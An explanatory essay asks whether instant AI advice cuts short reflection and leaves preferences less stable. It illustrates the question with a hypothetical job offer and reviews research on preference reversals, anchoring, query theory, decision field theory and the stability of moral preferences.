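# Does Instant AI Advice Make People's Preferences Less Reflective and Less Stable?

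## What is the worry about instant AI advice?

People often want something different after thinking about a choice for an hour, a night or a month. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude reply within seconds, and people ask them about jobs, money and relationships. The worry is that a quick, well-argued reply may settle a choice before the person has done the thinking that would have changed it. Psychologists can study what people do with advice, and philosophers ask which of a person's changing wishes should carry the most weight.

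Suppose that Ruth, an accountant in her thirties, gets a job offer at ten on a Tuesday morning. The firm is in a city three hours away, and the job comes with a fifth more pay and a team to run. Her present job is dull, but she likes her colleagues and lives ten minutes from her father, who is getting frail. The firm wants an answer by five o'clock on Friday. At eleven on Tuesday night she types all this into an AI assistant and asks whether to take the job. Four seconds later it recommends that she accept, because of the pay and the prospects, because she might always wonder about the job otherwise, and because she can visit her father at weekends. She feels relieved and thinks of writing to the firm before she goes to bed.

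Real people ask AI such questions. Fortune (2025) reported that more than one in three Americans had used an AI tool for general career decisions, though that category ranged from whether to relocate for work to how to prepare for an interview. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes a case closer to Ruth's. Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer in New York, used Claude to help decide whether to leave her job and how to tell her parents.

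### Preferences, first and considered

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in a choice or stated in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly defines it as a subjective, comparative evaluation. Ruth may like both jobs, or neither, and still prefer one. Some economists identify a preference with a pattern of choice, while many philosophers hold that it is a state of mind behind the choice. If Ruth accepts the new job on Tuesday night, anyone who infers preferences from choices will record that she prefers it, however little thought she put into her email.

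Preference stability means giving the same answer when faced with the same choice again. Ruth's preference is stable if she ranks the two jobs the same way on Friday as she did on Tuesday.

Coherence is the fit among a person's choices at one time. Suppose Ruth could also work for herself from home. She prefers the new job to her present one because of the pay, her present job to self-employment because of her colleagues, and self-employment to the new job because of her father. Each preference makes sense alone, but together they form a cycle. The standard objection to such cycles is the "money pump". A stamp collector with circular preferences over three stamps will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, and after three swaps she has her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a swap she prefers, however much she has already paid.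 Coherence and stability are independent. Ruth could have a coherent ranking on Tuesday and the reverse ranking, equally coherent, on Friday.

A considered preference is the one a person holds after time, information and thought. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described an ideal version as what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly", and with no errors of reasoning. There is no easy way to infer a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones. The ordinary sense is less demanding and comes in degrees. In this sense, Ruth's considered preference is the one she holds by Friday, after she has looked up rents, talked to her father and slept. Thinking can change her preference by changing her beliefs, as when she finds that the rent would use up the extra pay,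 or by changing how much she cares about something, as when she realizes that weekends with her father would not be enough for her.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on looking back, of a choice or of the way a preference came about. A person can approve of one without the other. For example, Ruth may be glad a year later that she moved but still dislike having let a chatbot decide. John Christman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) that many philosophers make this kind of endorsement a condition of autonomy, or self-government. Anthropic also uses the idea in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI assistant Claude to behave. There, acceptable reliance on Claude is reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection".

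A known weakness of endorsement as a test is that whatever distorted the first preference may distort the later approval too. If the assistant's framing of the offer shaped what Ruth wanted on Tuesday, it may also shape her satisfaction on Friday and any further reflection after that. Some philosophers therefore also ask whether the process that produced a desire was free of manipulation and other distorting influences.

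A preference can be stable without being reflective. Ruth has ordered the same coffee for ten years and has never compared it with anything else. A reflective preference can also change quickly. Suppose she spends three evenings on the job offer, decides to stay, and then learns that her father is going to live with her sister. She changes her mind at once, with good reason. Researchers who ask someone the same question twice can measure whether the preference is stable, but they need other evidence to tell whether the person thought about it.

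### The argument in four claims

With these terms the worry becomes an argument whose parts are open to separate tests:

1. A person's first preference often differs from her considered one.
2. The considered preference is steadier than the first, or better by some yardstick.
3. An instant answer cuts short the thinking that leads from the first preference to the considered one.
4. The assistant then serves the earlier preference, or learns from it.

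The worry assumes that thinking changes what people want fairly often, that it makes their preferences steadier or better, and that people don't keep thinking after a quick answer as they would have without one. If either of the first two assumptions were false, Ruth would lose nothing by stopping on Tuesday night, and the instant answer would save her three days of fretting.

An essay from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, bluntly states the claim about thinking cut short. It argues that AI gives people answers "stripped of context and deliberation" and also takes away their practice in making defensible decisions. One of these losses could happen without the other. Ruth might make a good choice about this job with the assistant's help and be a little worse at the next choice she has to make alone.

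Serving an early preference is easy to picture: Ruth asks for an acceptance letter, and the assistant drafts it before midnight. Learning from one takes more explaining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training assistants, people compare possible answers, developers fit a numerical reward to those comparisons, and they then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this kind of training treats preferences as static and free of context, when people in fact construct them from reasons and values and go on changing them. The commonest model of choice in the field gives the probability that a person picks option *c* as

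P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

where U is the value she places on outcomes, E[U(*c*)] is the value she can expect from *c*, and β stands for how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows she almost always chooses what is best for her. Suppose a system with a fixed U records that Ruth favoured the new job on Tuesday and her old one on Friday. The formula then fits best if the two jobs are worth exactly the same to her. Ruth was indifferent on neither day, and the three days of thought behind the Friday answer count for nothing. A system that records only Tuesday's answer does worse still, since it has no sign that she ever changed her mind.

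### How long is "instant"?

The word "instant" combines three separate periods. Ruth had the offer for thirteen hours before she asked about it, waited four seconds for the reply to begin, and then had sixty-six hours until the deadline. The machine's speed determines only the four-second wait, which engineers call response latency. Ruth decides how long to think before she asks, and she and the firm determine how long she waits before she acts.

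So the speed of an answer doesn't determine how long someone thinks before deciding. Ruth could get an instant recommendation on Tuesday, question it on Wednesday and turn the job down on Friday. If the assistant had taken ten minutes, she might have watched television while she waited, then accepted the job at a quarter past eleven without further thought.

Speed may still indirectly affect the rest of the timetable. When advice is always a few seconds away, people have less reason to think before asking for it, and a reply that reads like a finished argument may make more thought seem pointless. Gideon Nave, a researcher at the Wharton School, went further in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, saying that the mere existence of AI changes how people use intuition and deliberation. Slow advisers also used to give people time to think without meaning to. If Ruth had written to an old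 teacher, she would have had some days to think before the reply came. These are claims about people's habits in using AI, so measuring its response time cannot settle them.

### What makes a decision good

Calling a considered preference better than a first one requires a standard, and the obvious one, accuracy, covers only part of Ruth's problem. An assistant can be right or wrong about her notice period, the rents in the new city and the terms of the pension because, like quiz questions, these have the same correct answer no matter who is asked. But Ruth must also decide whether an interesting job is worth being three hours away from her father, and two people with the same facts could answer that differently without either making a mistake.

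Medical researchers met this difficulty when they began to test patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, point out that these choices arise only when several options are reasonable, so there is usually no clearly superior treatment to score against. A universal standard such as "longer life is better" doesn't work either, because some patients would give up some survival to avoid severe side effects. They define a high-quality decision as one in which the patient is informed and gets the treatment that fits her goals. To count as informed, she must answer factual questions correctly, because feeling well informed is not enough.

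One osteoarthritis trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, asked patients five factual questions a week after the consultation, such as how many of 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement. It counted patients as having made a good decision if they scored above 60 per cent and received the kind of treatment they preferred. If patients were unsure what they preferred, the trial counted their treatment as not matching their preference.

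The method works well for job offers up to a point, but it takes the stated preference as given. Suppose Ruth states her preference on Tuesday night, just after reading the assistant's reply, and accepts the job five minutes later. Her choice matches her stated preference perfectly, but we can't tell from that what she would have wanted by Friday. Fit with a person's values is a useful measure of instant advice only if somebody also asks about those values at another time, or in a way that the advice has not affected.

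Judging a decision by how it turns out is a poor alternative. Ruth's decision may have been sound even if the new firm collapses in six months. Sepucha and colleagues compare such decisions to bets, which should be judged by their odds. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, gives the same advice with an example from poker, where good players stick with the play that wins 51 per cent of the time and think little of anyone who calls it a mistake after one lost hand.

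Later satisfaction and regret look more promising, because they are at least the person's own. The review *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes regret as distress or remorse at the thought that another choice would have left one better off. On the usual scale, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I regret the choice that was made". But regret can come from knowing that one decided badly or from learning that the other option was better, and only the first kind is relevant to how Ruth used her Tuesday night. Regret can also change with time, so researchers disagree about when to measure it. Some want to do so straight after the decision, before hindsight affects the memory, while others prefer to wait because people keep reinterpreting a choice long after they make it.

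The National Academies guide lists four marks of a good decision: facts, values, practicality and adaptivity. The last two complicate the case for waiting. Practicality matters because even a perfect decision is useless to Ruth if she doesn't make it until Saturday. Adaptivity is the readiness to change course when facts or values change. By that standard, changing one's mind can be a merit, and stability alone cannot be the goal.

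Some choices can't be settled by comparing the options. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. The two careers may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, but they differ too much in kind for a coin toss to seem right. The person's existing reasons don't decide the matter, so she has to commit herself, for example by resolving to be someone who takes responsibility for others. An assistant that tells her which career is better wrongly treats the choice as having a correct answer. Other choices, such as whether to have a child, depend on experiences that nobody can value properly in advance, so neither a quick answer nor a month of thought can settle them.

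### The contrary hope

Villiger is nonetheless optimistic about much of what assistants can do. A rational decision requires beliefs about the options, their possible outcomes, and how likely and how important those outcomes are. An AI system can help with all of these, in some cases within seconds. Suppose Ruth is comparing two jobs. The assistant might suggest asking for two days a week at home or a start date in the spring, which she might never have considered. On her own, she could spend three nights going over the same few considerations and end up tired without understanding the choice much better. An assistant can also ask her questions, as a friend would, to start her reflecting and let her finish on her own.

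Another argument for deciding quickly is that searching and thinking take time and effort, so a sensible person stops when she expects that another hour would not improve the choice enough to be worth it. If good information comes sooner, she may reach that point sooner, and a short decision is then efficient. But, as Villiger concedes, people seldom know what another hour of searching would have turned up. They can learn roughly when to stop looking for a film by trying longer and shorter searches, but few people get enough job offers to learn in this way when to stop looking for a job.

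Villiger's case also makes the generous assumptions that the user is rational and can tell roughly how accurate the system's conclusions are, and that the system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data. Even then, he thinks it would be inappropriate to ask ChatGPT which career to choose and commit to whatever it says. A reason in the assistant's text becomes Ruth's own when she recognises it as a reason and adopts it. She could think about the four-second reply until Friday, or she could read nothing more before she accepts.

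## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Ruth's preference on Tuesday may differ from her preference on Friday because she has had a ranking of the two jobs all along and needs three days to discover it. Or she may have no ranking until something makes her produce one, and she may produce a different one each day. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it at the moment of choice from whatever comes to mind, instead of recalling it. The assistant's four-second reply may keep Ruth from discovering a ranking she already has, but if she has none, it helps to create her preference, as a bad day at the office or a phone call from her father might have done.

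### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence for construction comes from pairs of simple bets. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same:

- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

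Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each. Of the 173, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, although someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it.

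Careless mistakes cannot explain these reversals, because they should have been about equally common in both directions. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1 per cent. They weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Six always reversed in the expected direction and five sometimes did. The two psychologists later found the same pattern among experienced gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

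Their explanation is that people price a bet and choose between bets in different ways. Because a price is a sum of money, people start from the amount they could win and lower it for the odds and the possible loss, but they lower it far too little for the long shot. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. One student said that his assessment of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". When the researchers asked other students for buying prices, the overpricing largely disappeared. Reversals became less common but still outnumbered those in the opposite direction.

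Reversals also show that preferences can be stable without being coherent. One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three. He had also priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Few people are so consistent from one round to the next, but his choices contradict his prices. Like the stamp collector, he could fall victim to a money pump. Going by his last prices, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for 400. When the researchers pressed eleven students about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change anything.

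If job offers work like bets, the form of a question could affect Ruth's answer too. The question "Which job would you rather have?" lets her compare the jobs feature by feature, while "How much extra pay would it take to make you move?" starts her thinking about money. An assistant that asked only one of these questions would record a preference that the other might have reversed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the behaviour irrational. Rough pricing methods save effort, and they do little harm as long as nobody exploits them. But reversals make it risky to infer what someone values from a single kind of answer.

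### Anchored prices

The price people will pay for something can also depend on numbers unrelated to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes an experiment with 55 business students and six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they stated the most they would pay, known as willingness to pay or WTP. Some of these answers led to real sales. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

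The students' prices were nonetheless orderly. More than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The researchers call this combination of an arbitrary starting point and consistent later answers "coherent arbitrariness". They imagine a woman who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, and for whatever reason she agrees. To be consistent, she must also be willing to pay $25 for the rare bottle, and any prices she names later must be at least that high. Anyone who saw only her later answers would think she had known from the start what she was willing to pay.

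Lack of information about the products does not seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, students first listened to an unpleasant noise, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. They answered a hypothetical question about hearing it again for either 10 or 50 cents, then named the lowest payment they would take to listen to it, their willingness to accept (WTA). Those asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Ariely and colleagues also gave some students anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others the same anchors in reverse, each with a new noise. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same numbers. The students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, against 45 for those who had started at 10, although the most recent anchor pulled each group's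 price in the opposite direction.

In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported three studies in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Attempts to replicate the anchoring results have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had students price similar goods after a computer gave them random numbers. The correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 among sellers and was close to zero among buyers, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study, depending on the product. They found no anchoring for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 students roll a die to set the first price for a bottle of wine. Students with the highest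 rolls then asked for only 7 per cent more than those with the lowest, a difference that could be due to chance. In the original study, students with numbers in the top fifth offered two to three times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

On the other side, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran experiments with 392 students and found clear anchoring. They used both social security numbers and random numbers, in classrooms and in a laboratory, but these differences did not explain why earlier teams had disagreed. One reported failure to replicate was also weaker evidence against anchoring than it seemed. This rerun of the noise experiment found an effect about half the original size, which was not statistically significant. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data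 Colada, pointed out that nearly half the prices in the rerun were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down. The data were compatible with both no effect and a large one.

The average of many studies is a better guide than any one of these. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price. For openly random anchors the correlation was 0.21, so the anchor accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's prices. A meaningless number therefore seems to affect prices, but the threefold differences in the first experiment are not typical.

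The correlation was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as a price that another buyer had paid. An assistant's suggestion is more like these anchors than like a die roll. But it can be sensible to consider what someone else paid, so the higher correlation doesn't by itself show that people's preferences are arbitrary.

### Query theory

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain how people might construct a preference. According to the theory, a person facing a choice silently asks herself a series of questions, or queries, and answers them from memory. She may ask what is good about owning a mug, and then what is bad about it. She recalls the most reasons for the first query. By the second, she has less attention left, and the reasons she has just recalled make opposing ones harder to recall. She then judges the mug by the reasons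 she has collected. Because the situation affects which query comes first, two people with the same memories can form different preferences.

The three researchers wanted to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. But, as the forum post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?* points out, a gap between buying and selling prices may have nothing to do with ownership. According to query theory, the gap comes from the order in which people consider their reasons. Someone selling a mug first thinks of reasons to keep it, while someone buying one first thinks of reasons to do without it.

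To test this, experimenters asked people to list their thoughts in order while they settled on a price. They scored each list with

2 × (MR₋ − MR₊) / *n*

where MR₊ is the median position of the thoughts that raise the value, MR₋ is the median position of those that lower it, and *n* is the number of thoughts. A score of 1 means that all the favourable thoughts came first, and −1 that they all came last. Suppose Ruth's thoughts about the new job are the pay, the team, her father, the prospects and the rent, in that order. The favourable ones are in positions 1, 2 and 4 and the unfavourable ones in positions 3 and 5, so her score is 2 × (4 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. In the experiments sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the experimenters told people to answer the queries in the opposite order, for example by having sellers begin with the drawbacks, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank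 or vanished. This is stronger evidence than the scores, because a difference in scores alone could mean that people first settle on a price and then think of reasons for it.

An assistant's reply might act as the first query. This is an inference, because the theory is about questions people put to their own memories. Ruth's assistant began with the pay and the prospects, and it mentioned her father last, as a problem that weekend visits would solve. After reading the reply, she might think of fewer reasons to stay than if she had thought about him first. But reading someone else's reasons may not block people's memories the way recalling their own does. Ruth also had the offer for thirteen hours before she asked, which is plenty of time for queries of her own. And if the order of reasons matters this much, an assistant could just as easily correct a one-sided start by asking what she would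 miss about her present job.

### The case for preferences that already exist

In 1979, the economists Charles Plott and David Grether brought preference reversals, which are evidence for construction, to the attention of other economists. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but act on impulse and make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect those preferences. Someone who has never sold a lottery ticket may name a foolish price for one, just as a beginner at chess makes foolish moves despite wanting to win. Inconsistent choices in an experiment that gives people an unfamiliar task once may therefore reflect inexperience more than a lack of preferences. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a similar defence of standard economics, in which an average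 person with enough experience has fairly fixed preferences for common goods.

Early work by the marketing professor Itamar Simonson supported the view that people construct their preferences when they choose. It showed that shoppers often pick the middle option in a set, whatever it is, because it is the easiest to justify. In 2008, however, he argued that people also have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until they encounter the right object. Someone may be disposed to like liquorice before tasting it, and players may have been disposed to enjoy a motion-sensitive game controller before anyone had invented one. With Aner Sela, Simonson found initial evidence that liking for chocolate, jazz, science fiction films and hybrid cars is partly heritable. This would be hard to explain if such preferences came entirely from the wording of a question or the other items on a shelf.

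Some of the evidence for construction fits this view too. Ariely and colleagues could shift how much people would pay for a keyboard, but hardly anyone valued it below a trackball. Anchors also changed how much money students wanted to listen to a noise, but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. In these cases people seem to have known which things they liked or disliked more, but not how to express that in dollars. However, according to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay*, the surrounding options affect people's choices more than their stated prices, possibly because being asked for a price makes them think of what similar goods cost elsewhere.

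Neither of these aids helps Ruth much. She has no market price for an evening with her father, and she can't easily rank one job above the other the way people rank a good wine above an ordinary one. She may have inherited a need for company or a taste for running things, and she certainly loved her father before the firm called. But she may not have settled how much of one of these things she would give up for another, and people are most likely to construct this part of a preference on the spot.

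The two views differ on what extra time should do. If Ruth has a preference to discover, the effect of a poor start should wear off. By Friday, a Ruth who read the assistant's reply on Tuesday and a Ruth who never asked for it should be moving towards the same answer. If Ruth constructs her preference, more time lets her construct another one, and the result depends on what happens to come to mind on Wednesday and Thursday. The two Ruths might then end the week quite sure of opposite preferences.

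Plott's hypothesis, though, is about practice and feedback, and three evenings of thinking provide little of either. A day with the new team would provide more. The experiments on repetition give his hypothesis little support, since the casino gamblers were inconsistent despite plenty of practice with bets, and the first number still had an effect after nine rounds of noise.

Even when experienced people agree, they may not have had the preference beforehand. When Ariely and colleagues had people in small groups bid against each other in an auction for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise, the bids within each group converged on a level that depended on the number the group had started with. The groups with high and low anchors stayed far apart. To tell whether people are discovering their preferences or constructing them, researchers therefore have to give them different starting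 points and check whether the difference fades, not only whether their answers settle.

### What extra thinking time can do

Neither view explains how a person gets from many considerations to a single answer. In 1993 the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory, in which a preference builds up while a person thinks. At each moment she compares the options on one aspect of the choice, and the result changes a running total for each option. She chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold. While Ruth is thinking about pay, the total for the new job rises. When her attention moves to her father, the total for her present job catches up.

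A person who is hasty or short of time sets a low threshold, which can change her choice as well as speed it up. In a standard illustration with three options, her attention favours option C for the first third of a second, then shifts to the advantages of option A, which reaches the threshold after about two seconds. With a threshold about a third as high, she would have chosen C. Similarly, a persuasive reply on Tuesday night might bring the new job to Ruth's threshold before she has thought much about her father.

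In this theory, thinking longer doesn't always improve a choice. Suppose a second firm in the same distant city offers Ruth the same job at slightly lower pay. She has no reason to take it, but it may make the first offer look better. Researchers call this the attraction effect. In decision field theory, it arises because options suppress one another, which takes time, so the effect should grow as people think for longer. In experiments, longer deliberation does strengthen the effect, and time pressure weakens it.

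A simplified version of the theory makes it possible to calculate how thinking time affects stability. Suppose the evidence for option A over option B builds up at an average rate *v* per second, called the drift, with random noise of size *s*. After *T* seconds the total has a mean of *vT* and a standard deviation of *s*√*T*. If the person then picks A whenever the total is above zero, the chance that she picks A is

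*p* = Φ(*v*√*T* / *s*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The drift adds up in proportion to time and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so with longer thought the noise matters less. If she faces the same choice on two independent occasions, she gives the same answer when she picks A both times or B both times, which has probability

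*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *v* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, then after one second of thought *p* is 0.54 and her two answers agree about half the time, as two coin tosses would. After 25 seconds, *p* is 0.69 and the agreement rate is 0.57. After 100 seconds, *p* is 0.84 and the agreement rate is 0.73. With enough time, she would always choose A.

This assumes that the drift is the same on both occasions. But Ruth may care more about money on the day a bill arrives, and more about her father on the day he has a fall. Suppose, then, that the drift itself varies from one occasion to the next, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of choosing A becomes

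*p* = Φ(0.1 / √(0.2² + 1/*T*))

As *T* grows, 1/*T* approaches zero but 0.2² does not change, so *p* never exceeds Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, and agreement never exceeds about 0.57.

| Thinking time on each occasion | Agreement, same drift | Agreement, varying drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 seconds | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 100 seconds | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The ceiling exists because the drift favours B on 31 per cent of occasions, and thinking longer then only makes the person more likely to choose B. Extra time removes the noise within an occasion, but it cannot correct for the weight each consideration happens to have that day.

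Spreading the thinking over several days could help, provided the weights vary independently from day to day. If Ruth thought at length on four separate days and added up the results, the variation in drift would partly cancel out. Her chance of choosing A would approach 0.84, and two four-day efforts would agree 73 per cent of the time, compared with at most 57 per cent for two single evenings, however long.

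These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real people. Real people also tend to remember their last answer. If Ruth remembers on Friday that she favoured the new job on Tuesday, she may favour it again to be consistent, as the woman with the $25 wine did. Her two answers would then agree more often than the model predicts, even if her weights changed just as much.

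## Does thinking longer make preferences more stable?

According to decision field theory, people form a preference by adding up considerations over time. If this is right, thinking longer should make their answers more stable, up to a limit set by how much their priorities vary from day to day. To test this, researchers need to know how often people change their answers when nobody tries to influence them. They also need experiments that make some people think harder than others, because people who choose to take longer may be facing harder choices.

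### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients, each described by eight facts, should get the only available kidney. In one hard case, patient A had waited nine years for a transplant and patient B seven. A could also work longer hours afterwards and had no criminal record, while B had two convictions. But B had four dependants to A's two and would gain fifteen years of life instead of ten.

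Each session contained 60 such pairs, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients, so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair they had seen before. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

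response stability = (times she chose the patient she chose more often) / (times she saw the pair)

Someone who sees a pair of patients ten times and picks the same one eight times scores 0.8. The score can't fall below 0.5, and someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because one side would usually come up more often than the other. Even someone with an 80 per cent chance of picking patient A each time will give the same answer on two showings only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

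On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with fewer people and more sessions. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, each person gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. When people disagreed with one another about a pair, that figure fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair. After every choice, a window asked them to confirm it or go back. On the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time, so people who would answer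 differently another day seldom changed their minds right after answering.

People's measured attitudes to risk depend heavily on how they are asked. Goossens measured the risk preferences of a representative sample by different methods and found that the results seldom matched. By one strict measure, stability across methods was about 10 per cent, and the results varied about as much as they would if people had answered half of each method's questions at random. People are similarly inconsistent when they put a higher price on one bet but choose another. These results don't measure how much a person's attitude to risk changes over time.

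### Slow answers and unstable answers

People were less stable on the kidney pairs they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues scaled each person's response times from 0 for the fastest answer to 1 for the slowest. Stability was 0.08 lower for the slowest answers than for the fastest (for example, 0.82 instead of 0.90), even after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the pair was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues saw a similar pattern within single pairs. On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it.

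This does not show that thinking longer makes preferences less stable, because the participants chose how long to take. They probably took longer when the two patients seemed almost equal, which is also when an answer is most likely to change. Decision field theory predicts the same pattern. When the considerations are evenly balanced, the running totals take longer to reach the threshold, and a different option is more likely to reach it first the next time.

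Adjusting for difficulty only partly solves this problem. Keswani and colleagues estimated how hard each pair was by adding up the weights a person seemed to give the eight facts and checking how close the two patients' totals were. But a pair may be hard for reasons such totals can't capture. Someone might feel uneasy about holding a criminal record against a sick man, and so hesitate and answer differently each time.

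Other results from the same studies also suggest that long thought is unlikely to have caused the instability. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability was 92.1 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for all answers, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger study, the people whose answers and priorities both shifted the most answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose priorities stayed stable.

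### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose Ruth prefers the new job on Tuesday and her old one on Friday. She may have changed her mind after a talk with her father, or she may just have been tired on one of those days. Someone who sees only her two answers can't tell why they differ.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate noise from real change by fitting a formula to each person's 60 choices in each session, with a weight for every fact about the patients. If a person's answers vary but the weights stay the same, the variation is probably noise, whereas a change in the weights may mean that the person's priorities have changed. The researchers then split the 404 participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their weights. Both were steady for 147 people, and neither was for 153. Another 55 often changed their answers although their weights were steady, and 49 gave steady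 answers although their weights changed.

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading everything. Their later answers would be the better guide to what they want in the first case, and their earlier answers in the second.

The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures are even harder to interpret, because weights fitted to 60 choices are rough and would move somewhat even for a person whose priorities never changed. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated someone who follows fixed rules without exception and fitted a formula to each session of simulated choices. Formulas from different sessions agreed on 89 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 83 per cent for real people. The fitting method therefore accounts for most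 of the disagreement. The remaining six points could come from changing priorities or from random slips in people's answers. Formulas for two different people agreed on 78 per cent of pairs, only five points less than formulas for the same person in different sessions. This comparison slightly understates the difference, because the formulas compared between people drew on all of each person's sessions and were therefore less rough.

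Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell why a preference changed by looking only at people's choices, and that they also need to know people's reasons. But asking people for their reasons can change what they want.

### Explaining one's tastes

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) describes the best-known experiment on this effect, in which 49 students rated strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The rankings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings. For students who had analysed them, the correlation was 0.11, which is almost no relationship. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, some rated every feature of every course, and some did neither. The first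 two groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the third group's. Rating all the features also made the courses seem more alike.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out a weakness in the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes or forgotten them. In an early version, students who explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it agreed more with the experts, but there were only five of them. Agreement with experts also doesn't measure stability, and someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake.

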